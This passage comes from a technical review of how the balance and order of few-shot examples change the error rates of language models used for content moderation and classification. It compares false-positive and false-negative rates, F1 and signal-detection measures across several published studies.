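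Gemma-4 E4B is the exception. With the harmful examples last, it missed more harmful tweets and its precision fell, so it probably wrongly flagged more harmless ones too. An offset alone can't increase both kinds of error. Either this order made the model slightly worse at telling the classes apart, or the difference is noise. The gap in misses between the two orders is about 19 tweets out of 415, too few to support a strong conclusion.

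### How balance and order combine

Gnadt and colleagues report that balance and order interact strongly in Qwen and EuroLLM and hardly at all in the two Gemma models. An interaction means that the effect of the order depends on the balance. Qwen had its best F1, 0.704, with balanced examples and the harmful ones first. EuroLLM had its best, 0.663, with proportional examples in random order. (All F1 scores from this study are averages over the harmful and harmless classes.)

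The error rates below are calculated from the reported averages and individual scores, and could be off by two or three percentage points.

| Examples | Qwen: false-positive rate | Qwen: false-negative rate | Qwen: F1 | EuroLLM: false-positive rate | EuroLLM: false-negative rate | EuroLLM: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, harmful last | 34% | 18% | 0.59 | 70% | 8% | 0.36 |
| Balanced, random order | 29% | 29% | 0.60 | 57% | 13% | 0.45 |
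| Balanced, harmful first | 9% | 49% | 0.70 | 39% | 23% | 0.54 |
| Proportional, harmful last | 12% | 56% | 0.65 | 17% | 42% | 0.65 |
| Proportional, random order | 4% | 67% | 0.67 | 10% | 57% | 0.66 |
| Proportional, harmful first | 1% | 83% | 0.61 | 2% | 73% | 0.66 |

Misses rise at every step down the table, and wrongful flags nearly always fall. Using fewer harmful examples and putting them earlier both make the model more likely to answer "False". In Qwen, either change alone improves F1 compared with balanced examples that have the harmful ones last. Together they overcorrect, and the model misses about five out of six harmful tweets.

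So the interaction between balance and order may come mostly from how F1 is calculated and not from the model. F1 is low when a model flags nearly everything or nearly nothing, and it peaks in between. A further push towards "False" therefore raises F1 on one side of the peak and lowers it on the other. If the scores in each class followed bell curves with equal spread, the effects of balance and order on the threshold would roughly add up. Moving the harmful examples from last to first would shift Qwen's threshold by about 0.9 standard deviations with either balance, and EuroLLM's by about 0.7 with balanced examples and 0.9 with proportional ones.

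Gnadt and colleagues also conclude that order has a negligible effect with proportional examples, except in Qwen. That is true of F1, but the false-negative rate can still change greatly. Across the three orders, EuroLLM's F1 stays at about 0.65 or 0.66 while its false-negative rate ranges from about 42% to 73%. A team that compared only F1 scores would think any of the three orders was suitable.

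### Why F1 and recall favour different prompts

On average, proportional examples gave a higher F1 than balanced ones in all four models, and putting the harmful examples first gave a higher F1 than the other two orders. Balanced examples gave higher recall in all four models, but their F1 was lower because harmless tweets outnumber harmful ones by almost seven to one. A one-point rise in the false-positive rate therefore adds 28 errors, while a one-point rise in the false-negative rate adds only four.

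Take Gemma-4 E4B, with counts calculated from the averages:

| | Balanced | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 333 | 216 |
| Misses | 82 | 199 |
| Wrongful flags | 1,026 | 328 |
| Total errors | 1,108 | 527 |
| F1, harmful class | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| F1, harmless class | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Average F1 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The proportional prompt avoids about 700 wrongful flags but adds 117 misses, which is about six fewer wrongful flags for each extra miss. It is the better prompt only if a miss is less than about six times as bad as a wrongful flag. Comparing F1 scores can't determine which prompt is better, because F1 gives both errors equal weight. The ratio also depends on how common harmful posts are. If the error rates stayed the same on a platform where 1% of posts are harmful, the proportional prompt would avoid about 86 wrongful flags for each extra miss.

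Gnadt and colleagues argue that recall matters most because they see these models as a way to select tweets for human review. They therefore prefer balanced examples with the harmful ones last, while still monitoring precision. But recall alone is a poor guide, since a model can reach 100% by flagging everything. In the same study, GPT-5.5 was given only the titles of the legal sections and no examples. It missed none of the harmful tweets but wrongly flagged about 61% of the harmless ones. With the recommended order and balance, EuroLLM would send nearly three quarters of all tweets to the reviewers, which would save them little work.

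### The tuned prompt on new tweets

For Gemma-4 26B, proportional examples with the harmful ones first did best in cross-validation. Gnadt and colleagues entered this tuned version in the competition, along with the default, which used balanced examples in random order. The organisers scored both on 577 new tweets. The tuned version got an F1 of 0.70 and the default got 0.72.

This doesn't show that the default is better. If harmful tweets were as common in the new set as in the old one, the new set contained only about 73 of them. At these error rates, each additional harmful tweet a model catches raises F1 by about 0.004, so five tweets could account for the whole gap. The tuned version's lead in cross-validation was also small, probably one or two hundredths. When researchers try six combinations and keep the best, part of the best one's lead is usually luck and disappears on new data.

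Gemma-4 26B also had the least to gain, because its errors hardly depended on the examples. EuroLLM would be a fairer test, since its average F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.66 with proportional examples, but Gnadt and colleagues did not enter it. They did enter Gemma-4 E4B with proportional examples, harmful ones first, and it scored only 0.56, although proportional examples had raised its average F1 from 0.57 to 0.68 in cross-validation. This entry used a shorter legal description and a different way of choosing examples, so the balance may not explain the low score. Still, the same description and selection method had reached 0.61 in cross-validation with balanced examples in random order.

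The competition results include only F1 scores, so we can't tell from them whether the shift from wrongful flags to misses carried over to the new tweets. It could have, even though the gain in F1 did not. A consistent shift across 3,263 tweets is much less likely to be due to chance than a 0.02 difference in F1.

For comparison, the winning entry by Steigerwald and colleagues, a vote among nine fine-tuned models, scored 0.83. The balance and order of examples matter little compared with that gap, at least for a team with thousands of labelled tweets.

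### What "unbalanced" means in the YouTube study

Bonagiri and colleagues compared balanced and unbalanced examples for two models, GPT-4o-Mini and Mistral-7B, which judged YouTube videos by their titles. Balanced prompts contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, while unbalanced prompts contained the examples that best covered the content of the new title, whatever their labels. The models were generally more accurate with unbalanced prompts, across different numbers of examples and three ways of measuring similarity.

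This gives little support for proportional examples, because the two studies chose examples differently. In the GermEval study, every tweet got the same number of harmful examples, so the number contained no information about the tweet. In the YouTube study, the number varied from video to video. A title about a gambling trick brings up mostly harmful examples about gambling, while a title about baking bread brings up mostly harmless ones, so the mix of labels is evidence about the video.

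This evidence can be strong. If each retrieved example independently has a 70% chance of sharing the new video's label, six harmful examples and two harmless ones raise the odds that the video is harmful by a factor of (0.7 / 0.3)⁴, or about 30. If the software always picks four of each, the mix is not evidence either way. Real examples resemble each other, so they are not independent and the true factor would be smaller.

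The GermEval data show the same effect on a smaller scale. As a baseline, Gnadt and colleagues gave each new tweet the label of the training tweet that shared the most distinctive words with it. When that training tweet was harmful, the new tweet was harmful 39% of the time, about three times the overall rate of 12.7%.

In the YouTube setting, a model can therefore benefit from leaning towards the majority label of its examples. With a fixed number of harmful examples, the same tendency only adds an offset. Relevance could also explain part of the YouTube result, because the software may have to skip a close match for a more distant one to get four examples of each class. Bonagiri and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately. One way to do so would be to keep the unbalanced examples but replace their labels with neutral words.

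The unbalanced examples probably weren't skewed overall either. Bonagiri and colleagues used 3,000 videos, half harmful and half harmless. If the pool of examples was also evenly split, the harmful-heavy prompts for some videos would roughly offset the harmless-heavy prompts for others. We therefore can't tell from the study what would happen if a moderation team used the same seven harmless examples and one harmful one for every video.

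In their reordering test, Bonagiri and colleagues compared the order in which the software had picked the examples with an order that put the most similar example last, next to the new title. Neither order sorted the examples by label. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-Mini were more accurate with the most similar example last, while Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B did better with the original order. A model with recency bias could benefit from having the most similar example last if that example usually has the right label for the new title. But the same order would hurt a model that tends to avoid the last label, or one that gives the last example too much weight when its label is wrong for the new title. We can't tell from the accuracy scores which of these happened.

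### Which errors the accuracy scores hide

Both YouTube tests measured only accuracy. On an evenly split test set, accuracy stays the same when one error rate rises as much as the other falls. Unbalanced examples could have lowered wrongful flags, misses or both.

Bonagiri and colleagues report precision and recall for their main results, but these appear to be averages over the harmful and harmless classes, since recall is almost identical to accuracy. With 14 examples, Mistral-7B had an accuracy of 71.2% and an average precision of 74.3%. These figures imply that one of its error rates was about 11% and the other about 47%, but not which was which. Mistral-7B could have wrongly flagged nearly half of the harmless videos or missed nearly half of the harmful ones.

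The same calculation gives error rates of about 18% and 25% for GPT-4o-Mini, though again we don't know which rate is which. So even the two models in the study's balance test may have started with very different offsets, and changing the balance could have affected them differently.

### An offset or worse discrimination?

The GermEval results look like an offset, because one error rate rose as the other fell. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, gives a way to check, with one measure for separation and another for the willingness to flag. With H for recall, FA for the false-positive rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, the two measures are:

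d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means better separation, and a higher c means a greater reluctance to flag. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used these measures on a related question, when models refuse users' requests. They gave 13 models different system prompts and compared refusals of safe and unsafe requests. A prompt that stressed refusing lowered c relative to one that stressed answering, from 0.55 to 0.30 on average, and did so in every model. The average d′ for the different kinds of prompt changed less consistently, and its largest significant difference was between 2.25 and 2.46. Their prompts contained different instructions and not different examples, but the same calculation works for the GermEval averages:

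| Model | d′, balanced | d′, proportional | c, balanced | c, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 1.68 | 1.60 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 1.21 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.18 | 1.11 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.96 | 1.25 | −0.57 | 0.80 |

In the first three models, separation hardly changed. Switching between balanced and proportional examples changed almost only how readily the models flagged content, so a new threshold could probably have had much the same effect. EuroLLM's separation also seems to have improved with proportional examples, which a new threshold could not have achieved.

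These values depend on the assumption that the scores in both classes follow bell curves with the same spread. If the spreads differ, d′ can change when only the threshold moves, or stay the same when separation gets worse. Each GermEval prompt produced a single pair of error rates, which isn't enough to test the assumption. To test it, researchers would need the probability of "True" for every tweet, so they could calculate both error rates at many thresholds and compare the resulting curves. The area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate doesn't depend on the threshold, so a pure offset leaves it unchanged. Neither Gnadt and colleagues nor Bonagiri and colleagues report any measure of this kind for balance or order.

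Other researchers have made such comparisons, though not for the examples in a moderation prompt. *TWGuard* (2026) compares a guard model for Taiwan trained on naturally imbalanced data with one trained on balanced data. The model trained on imbalanced data had fewer wrongful flags and slightly lower recall. It also had higher precision at most levels of recall, so an offset alone can't explain the difference. *Represented but misread* changed the prompt's stated share of one class from 20% to 80% and measured the shift in log-odds directly. In models without post-training, the shift was nearly the same for every text, as the offset model predicts, but it was only 6 to 51% as large as Bayes' rule requires.

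Both moderation studies also chose new examples for each post, so they don't show how balance and order affect errors with a fixed set used for every post, where a single unusual example affects every verdict. Neither study tested a realistic share of harmful posts. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* and found only 2.7% harmful, compared with 12.7% of the GermEval tweets and half of the YouTube videos. If examples were drawn in proportion to that 2.7%, most prompts with eight examples would contain no harmful ones, and neither study tested this.

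## Do newer and larger models still lean towards the majority of their examples?

Zhao and colleagues described majority-label bias in GPT-3, and the four much newer models in the GermEval study still flagged less when fewer of their examples were harmful. Two other studies found little of this bias. *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) concluded that uneven labels hardly matter, and *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) found an effect only in extreme cases. But *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) found that commercial models gave more positive answers as the share of positive examples grew. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) found a large effect in one direction and none in the other, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports a strong effect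 in one model and almost none in another.

None of these five studies is about moderation, and they differ in almost every other way too:

| Study | Task | Models | Examples in the prompt | Splits tested | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Sentiment, topics, question types, whether one text implies another | GPT2-Large, GPT2-XL, GPT-J | 16 | About 8:8, 5:11 and 1:15 on two-class tasks | F1, averaged over classes |
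| Reif and Schwartz | 197 two-class text tasks | Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B | 8 | 4:4 to 8:0, in both directions | F1 and two measures of bias |
| *Salamandra Technical Report* | Sentiment of film reviews | Salamandra 2B and 7B | 4 | 3:1 and 4:0, in both directions | Link between majority label and answer |
| Xu and colleagues | Cancer in skin photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Same number throughout | Rising share of positives, up to all | Share of positive answers |
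| Ahmad and colleagues | Judging answers to questions about videos | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 1:3, 2:2 and 3:1 | Both kinds of error |

### Why the older studies found so little

Wang and colleagues tested models with 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters, which were small and old even in 2023. These are their average F1 scores on the two-class tasks:

| Model | Even split | About 5:11 | About 1:15 |
|---|---|---|---|
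| GPT2-Large | 49.1 | 49.4 | 46.1 |
| GPT2-XL | 41.1 | 52.6 | 39.3 |
| GPT-J | 52.5 | 53.6 | 53.5 |

On an evenly split test set, random guessing gets an F1 of about 50, and giving the same answer every time gets about 33. So these models did little better than guessing even with balanced examples, which left little room for their scores to drop. The scores also varied with the choice of examples, with standard deviations of up to 20 points.

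GPT2-XL may have had a majority-label bias. Its F1 score rises and then falls as positive examples become rarer, which could happen if it answered "positive" too often with an even split, at about the right rate with five positive examples, and too rarely with one. F1 alone can't confirm this.

Wang and colleagues also added up the attention that the models gave to each class's label words, and found it was roughly equal even when one class had ten times as many examples. This fits poorly with the attention account, which predicts more attention for the larger class. However, Yu and Ananiadou's evidence for that account came from a few particular attention heads, and Wang and colleagues do not report results for individual heads.

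Reif and Schwartz ran a much broader test. Neither performance nor bias got much worse until seven or all eight of the examples had the same label. One of their bias measures, the relative standard deviation (RSD), compares a model's accuracy on the different classes. For two equally common classes with accuracies a and b, it comes to:

RSD = |a − b| / (a + b)

With eight examples, the Llama-2 models had an average RSD of around 0.4 across all their tasks. On a two-class task, a model would have an RSD of 0.4 if it correctly classified 84% of one class and 36% of the other. The models therefore strongly preferred some labels even without deliberately uneven examples.

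This matters because Reif and Schwartz tested every uneven split in both directions and averaged the results. As in the GermEval study, uneven examples can worsen a model's existing lean or correct it, depending on their direction. Take the bell-curve illustration from earlier, with a model that starts at an offset of +1, and suppose that uneven examples move the offset by 0.7 either way:

| Examples | Offset | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | RSD |
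|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | +1.0 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 0.13 |
| Mostly harmful | +1.7 | 42.1% | 0.7% | 0.26 |
| Mostly harmless | +0.3 | 12.9% | 6.3% | 0.04 |

The average RSD of the two uneven prompts is 0.15, close to the balanced prompt's 0.13. Yet one of the uneven prompts leads to more than three times as many wrongly flagged harmless posts as the other. Averaging over both directions is a reasonable way to test whether uneven examples make models more biased in general, but a moderation team can't use that average to predict what its own uneven prompt will do.

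Even if the result is taken at face value, the balance of examples could still affect moderation. Seven examples out of eight is an extreme split for film reviews, but proportional examples had that split in the GermEval study. At the prevalence on Bluesky, most proportional sets would contain only harmless examples. Reif and Schwartz did find more bias at these splits.

*In-Context Fixation* also reports a steep drop in accuracy at this end of the range. In its simplest task, the prompt gave eight examples and the model had to label descriptions as "dog" or "cat". With balanced examples, the base model Qwen3-8B labelled 86% of the dog descriptions correctly. This fell to 42% when seven of the examples were "cat", and to 0% when all eight were.

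### Positive answers in medical images

Xu and colleagues ran their test partly because earlier work had suggested that newer models might resist majority-label bias. They used 104 test photographs of skin lesions, a quarter of them malignant, and 100 chest X-rays, half of them showing a collapsed lung. As they raised the share of positive examples in the prompt, the share of the models' answers that were positive rose almost in a straight line, except in two X-ray results where every example was positive. They left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of the X-ray test because it declined to answer so often.

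A nearly straight line means that moderate imbalance matters too. Since the test images stayed the same, each extra positive answer was either a newly found case or a false alarm. Xu and colleagues do not report how many there were of each. If the models had picked the extra skin photographs at random, about three quarters would have been false alarms.

The lean could also depend on the kind of item. In another test, Xu and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed but drew more of the malignant ones from patients with either dark or light skin. The share of positive answers differed between the two groups of test patients by up to 30 percentage points. When they did the same with men's and women's X-rays, the difference was closer to 10 points, perhaps because the models were worse at telling sex from an X-ray than skin type from a photograph.

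If this carries over to moderation, a prompt with a 50/50 balance of examples could still bias the model. For example, if all the examples that mention a certain religion are harmful, the model might flag more posts about that religion but no more posts about anything else. Changing the threshold for all posts could not correct this, because the offset would differ from post to post.

### When accuracy stays flat and the errors change

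Ahmad and colleagues studied a judge model, which takes a question about a video, the correct answer and another model's answer, and then accepts or rejects the other model's answer. They varied the examples in the judge's prompt while keeping the answers it judged the same. They compared its verdicts with a human consensus on 200 answers from each of two datasets. When the two human annotators disagreed, another language model decided.

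On one dataset, people accepted 113 of the answers and rejected 87, so the two classes were fairly even. Here are the judge's errors with one of the two balanced sets and with the set that had three "accept" examples out of four:

| | Two "accept" examples out of four | Three out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly accepted | 33 of 87 (38%) | 66 of 87 (76%) |
| Wrongly rejected | 36 of 113 (32%) | 7 of 113 (6%) |
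| Total errors | 69 | 73 |
| Accuracy | 65.5% | 63.5% |

The judge accepted twice as many bad answers and rejected far fewer good ones. Its accuracy changed by only two points, because 29 fewer wrongful rejections nearly offset 33 more wrongful acceptances. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the balance of the examples hardly mattered. On the other dataset, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 67.5% while wrongful acceptances rose from 44% to 71%.

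When three of the four examples were "reject", the judge still accepted about as many answers as people did, rather than fewer. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that it already leaned towards accepting, so the "reject" examples first had to overcome that lean. But with balanced examples, its acceptance rate was within 2.5 points of the human rate, sometimes above and sometimes below, so there is little sign of such a lean.

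The result could also be due to chance, because each uneven split was tested with only one set of examples. The set with three "accept" examples also had a different mix of question types. In a related test with one example per prompt, the acceptance rate ranged from 53% to 71% depending on the example. Several sets for each split would be needed to tell whether the effect has only one direction.

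### Easy and ambiguous items

Film reviews are usually clearly positive or negative, while a photograph of a skin lesion may be hard to classify even for a specialist. The same offset changes many more verdicts on hard items, because more of them are borderline. In the bell-curve illustration, an offset of +1 has these effects on an easy and a hard task when half of the items are harmful:

| Task | Mean scores | Share flagged, no offset | Share flagged, offset +1 | False-positive rate, before and after |
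|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −4 and +4 | 50% | 51% | 0.4%, 2.3% |
| Hard | −1 and +1 | 50% | 70% | 25%, 50% |

One model could therefore show almost no majority-label bias on easy items while another with the same offset shows a large bias on hard items. This might explain why Salamandra's results on film reviews differ from Xu and colleagues' results on medical images, but it is a guess, because neither study measured the offset and they used different models.

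Moderation involves both easy and hard items. Most posts on a gardening forum are plainly harmless, so a small offset won't change the verdicts on them. The GermEval tweets were much harder, because even the harmless ones were often abusive. A test on randomly chosen posts may therefore show a small shift in the false-positive rate even when the shift among heated arguments is large.

The number of examples explains less, since Wang and colleagues saw little change with 16 examples and Ahmad and colleagues saw a large one with four. The Bayesian account predicts that more examples at the same uneven split will produce a larger offset, but none of the five studies reports testing this directly.

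### Model size and instruction tuning

The *Salamandra Technical Report* has the neatest comparison because it covers two sizes of model from the same family. It also compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with instruction-tuned models, which have been further trained to follow instructions. It uses Cramér's V, which here ranges from 0 if the majority label has no connection with the model's answer to 1 if it determines the answer.

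| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.12 | 0.01 |

If a model gives both answers equally often overall, a V of 0.33 means it answers "positive" 33 percentage points more often after mostly positive examples than after mostly negative ones. In the larger instruction-tuned model, the difference is about one point. Reif and Schwartz also found that instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to an uneven mix of examples.

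These results don't show that the offset itself shrank. Post-trained models also tend to have more widely spread log-odds, which alone could make the bias nearly disappear on easy film reviews. GPT-4o and the other commercial models that Xu and colleagues tested were instruction-tuned too, and they still followed their examples on medical images.

Size does not reliably predict the effect across different families either. In the GermEval study, EuroLLM, with 22 billion parameters, changed more than the much smaller Gemma-4 E4B. *In-Context Fixation* reports that larger models lose more accuracy when all the examples have the same label, but the larger models also started with higher accuracy. On the dog descriptions, Pythia-1B fell from 56% to 0% and Qwen3-8B from 86% to 0%.

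The benefit of instruction tuning can depend on how the prompt is formatted. Chat models are trained with a template that marks where each turn begins and ends. According to *In-Context Fixation*, instruction-tuned models that received the prompt as plain text lost 52 to 87 percentage points of accuracy when all examples had the same label. With the chat template, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost 18 points, though the template helped less consistently in other model families.

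A single example can cause a strong lean. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, Phi-4 gave nearly every item the same label after seeing one example. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) describes a similar failure in a much larger model. GPT-4o sorted students into "sensing" and "intuitive" learners, and with examples in its prompt it recognised 112 of 114 sensing learners and none of the 39 intuitive ones. It also favoured sensing learners without examples, so the examples strengthened an existing preference. For another pair of learning styles, the examples reversed the model's preference.

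### Prompts with hundreds of examples

Recent models accept prompts long enough to hold hundreds or thousands of examples. More examples could help a model distinguish the classes, but they could also make it more likely to treat one class as rare.

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, gave three Qwen3.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B between 128 and 1,024 examples of steps in a chain of reasoning, each labelled correct or incorrect. The models then judged new steps. Most examples were correct, and so were most of the new steps, which makes incorrect steps comparable to harmful posts. Each cell gives the share of incorrect steps that the model missed, followed by the share of correct steps that it wrongly rejected:

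| Task | Correct steps among the examples | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 95% | 87%, 5% | 90%, 0% | 93%, 0% | 100%, 1% |
| Logical deduction | 66–70% | 94%, 3% | 2.5%, 45% | 19%, 1% | 99%, 0% |
| Arithmetic | 77% | 58%, 22% | 56%, 15% | 47%, 18% | 100%, 0% |
| Tracking objects | 77–78% | 47%, 49% | 30%, 23% | 60%, 2% | 100%, 0% |
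| Sorting words | 82–86% | 83%, 2% | 0%, 100% | 54%, 1% | 100%, 0% |

Llama-3.1-8B nearly always gave the majority label. On the bracket task it caught one of 270 incorrect steps, but its accuracy was still 94%. Qwen3.5-27B did better but missed about half or more of the incorrect steps on four of the five tasks. On the word-sorting task, Qwen3.5-9B favored the minority label instead, rejecting every step although 82% of its examples were correct.

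Mo and colleagues did not vary the balance, so some of these leans may have existed without any examples. But the examples did contain useful information. A separate prediction model that received the same examples and worked from Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations caught 93 of the 104 incorrect steps in the object-tracking task, while Qwen3.5-27B itself caught 42. The separate model was not better at everything, and in arithmetic it wrongly rejected 43% of the correct steps.

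Across all 50 benchmarks in the study, adding examples raised Qwen3.5-27B's average accuracy from 74.0% to 78.8% but lowered it for the three smaller models. The benchmarks include hate-speech datasets and ToxicChat, a collection of messages to a chatbot, and some prompts contained up to 4,096 examples. However, the study compares few-shot prompts on these datasets as part of an average accuracy for all safety tasks, which doesn't separate wrongful flags from misses.

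### Current frontier and reasoning models

A search found no tests that vary the balance of moderation examples in a current frontier model or in a model that reasons before answering. The commercial models in Xu and colleagues' study date from 2024. Gnadt and colleagues turned reasoning off for their GermEval test of balance, and Mo and colleagues did the same with the Qwen models.

A reasoning model might lean less towards the majority of its examples because it writes out an analysis of the post before giving a verdict. If the analysis concludes that the post insults someone, the label "unsafe" follows almost automatically, and a moderate offset towards "safe" would change little. But the examples are also in the prompt while the model writes its analysis. Seven harmless examples might lead it to read an ambiguous remark as a joke and so label it "safe". This bias would be harder to correct,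 because the final label could have a probability close to 1 even though the examples had influenced the reasoning behind it.

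## How much does order matter by itself, and can a good order be found in advance?

A team can arrange eight examples in 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 orders. If four are harmful and four harmless, the labels can form 70 patterns, such as all the harmful ones first or alternating labels. Each pattern covers 24 × 24 = 576 orders, because the four examples with each label can fill their positions in 24 ways. The GermEval study compared only two of the 70 patterns with a random order, but even those two shifted many errors from one kind to the other.

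Testing every order on just 250 posts would take about ten million model calls, so researchers have looked for a pattern that usually works, or for a way to score a small sample of orders that takes little computation.

### How far apart the orders are

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four film reviews on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave an accuracy above 85%, while others did about as well as guessing. Most of the failing orders made the model give one label far too often, as a large offset would.

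Larger models' scores varied less on some tasks. With the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation across different prompts was only 0.6 points for classifying film reviews, but 7.3 points for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Adding more examples made the GPT-2 models more accurate but left large differences between orders.

Good orders did not transfer between models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The six possible label patterns didn't rank consistently across models either.

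Order seems to matter less in newer models, at least for accuracy. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-5 nano, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Reordering the same examples produced an average standard deviation in accuracy of 2.0 percentage points, and swapping in different examples produced 2.3, so the choice of examples mattered only slightly more than their order. However, none of the tasks was moderation, and the study measured only accuracy, not the two error rates.

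*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) measures both false positives and missed posts in detecting promotion of illicit goods or services. It reports a much higher false-positive rate when the illicit examples are near the end of the prompt. Putting the harmless examples last reduces false positives, but the model may miss more illicit posts. Recency bias predicts this shift, and three of the four GermEval models changed in the same direction. In *Seeing the Unseen*, the effect was strongest with few examples and became marginal with many, unlike in the GPT-2 experiments. The newer study builds a new prompt for each item, which may explain part of the difference.

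### Choosing an order without labelled data

A team could simply try some orders on labelled posts and keep the best. Lu and colleagues wanted a method for people who have no labels beyond the examples themselves, so they had the model produce its own test items:

1. Write out every order of the examples, which makes 24 orders for four examples.
2. Give the model each order as a prompt and let it continue by writing a new item with a label. Collect the new items and throw away their labels, which may be wrong.
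3. Classify all the collected items with each order in turn.
4. For each order, calculate the entropy of the predicted labels, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of items that receive a given label and the sum runs over all labels.
5. Keep the orders with the highest entropy. Lu and colleagues kept the top four.

Entropy is highest when the labels are evenly spread. Suppose the gardening forum's model has written 24 test posts, and three of the orders classify them like this:

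| Order | Safe | Unsafe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 0.69 |
| B | 18 | 6 | 0.56 |
| C | 23 | 1 | 0.17 |

The method would choose order A and reject order C, which gives nearly every post the same label. The method doesn't check whether any of the labels are right. It works to the extent that a large offset is what makes an order bad, as was usually the case in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Across eleven text classification tasks, this method improved scores by an average of 13% in relative terms. For the largest GPT-2, accuracy on film reviews rose from 66.8% to 81.8%, while using the true labels to choose the best four orders would have given 86.1%. Most of the gain came from the smaller models. For the largest GPT-3, the average score across the eleven tasks rose only from 80.6 to 81.7.

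A variant rates each order by the average entropy of the model's probabilities for individual items, which penalises orders that make the model overconfident. It improved scores by 9.6%.

### Even predictions when harm is rare

Rewarding an even spread of labels makes sense if the classes are about equally common, as they were in eight of the eleven datasets, but in moderation they rarely are. Suppose 10% of posts are harmful. With an order that leads the model to classify every post correctly, the model flags 10% of them, and the entropy is 0.33. With an order that leads it to flag 40%, the entropy is 0.67, so the method would choose that order even though the model would wrongly flag at least a third of the harmless posts.

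In the earlier bell-curve illustration, with 1% of posts harmful, entropy is highest at an offset of about +2, where the system flags half of all harmless posts.

The damage depends on where the test items come from. A model that writes the test items will probably imitate the examples, so if half the examples are harmful, perhaps half the invented posts will be too. An even split is then about right for those posts, and in the illustration the method would pick an offset of 0, where both error rates are 9.1%. The method does much worse if a team uses real posts as test items, or if its examples are proportional and the invented posts are therefore mostly harmless.

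Xu, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions*, tried a different target. They drew 24 random orders of eight examples and ran each on 256 real, unlabelled items. They then kept the four orders whose average predicted probabilities came closest to the known share of each label. Two of their thirteen datasets contain offensive and hateful tweets. This table gives the accuracy of four of the nine models, which are all from 2023 or earlier:

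| Model | Offensive: random orders | Offensive: even split | Offensive: known share | Hateful: random orders | Hateful: even split | Hateful: known share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 56.3% | 59.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 49.4% | 50.1% |
| OPT-13B | 49.4% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 55.8% | 52.4% | 52.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | 68.3% | 67.9% | 68.4% | 55.8% | 57.2% | 59.1% |
| LLaMA-13B | 64.6% | 56.2% | 68.4% | 51.1% | 56.0% | 56.5% |

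Choosing example orders that split a model's predictions evenly between flagged and unflagged raised accuracy on offensive tweets by about three points for GPT-J and OPT-13B, but lowered it by more than eight points for LLaMA-13B. This could be because an even split means more flags from a model that flags too little and fewer from one that flags more than half of all tweets, though accuracy alone can't confirm this.

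Targeting an even split sometimes helped on imbalanced data. Across all the imbalanced datasets, it raised LLaMA-13B's average accuracy from 59.8% to 62.4%, while targeting the known share raised it to 64.2%. Even when an even split is the wrong target, it can still improve on an order that leads the model to give nearly everything the same label.

Choosing an order by matching the known share of offensive tweets also has a weakness. With this method, three of the four models have suspiciously identical accuracy, 68.4%, in classifying tweets as offensive or neutral. They may have called nearly every tweet neutral. If a model gives every tweet a 30% probability of being offensive, its average probability matches a known share of about 30%, but it flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5. Matching the share of flagged tweets instead of the average probability would avoid this.

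### Searching with labelled posts

Choosing orders by entropy seems to help little with more recent models. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, compared several ways to order examples on five tasks, none of them moderation. With Qwen2.5-7B, the entropy method did no better than leaving the examples in their original order, and with Llama-3.1-8B it gained about one point. But they describe the method as choosing orders that make the model consistently confident, which is nearly the opposite of what Lu and colleagues proposed, so they may have tested a different method.

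Searching with labelled data worked better. These are the average accuracies with eight examples:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Entropy, as Batorski and Swoboda describe it | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| Best of many random orders on labelled items | 74.8% | 75.9% |
| PLR, best version | 76.1% | 77.4% |

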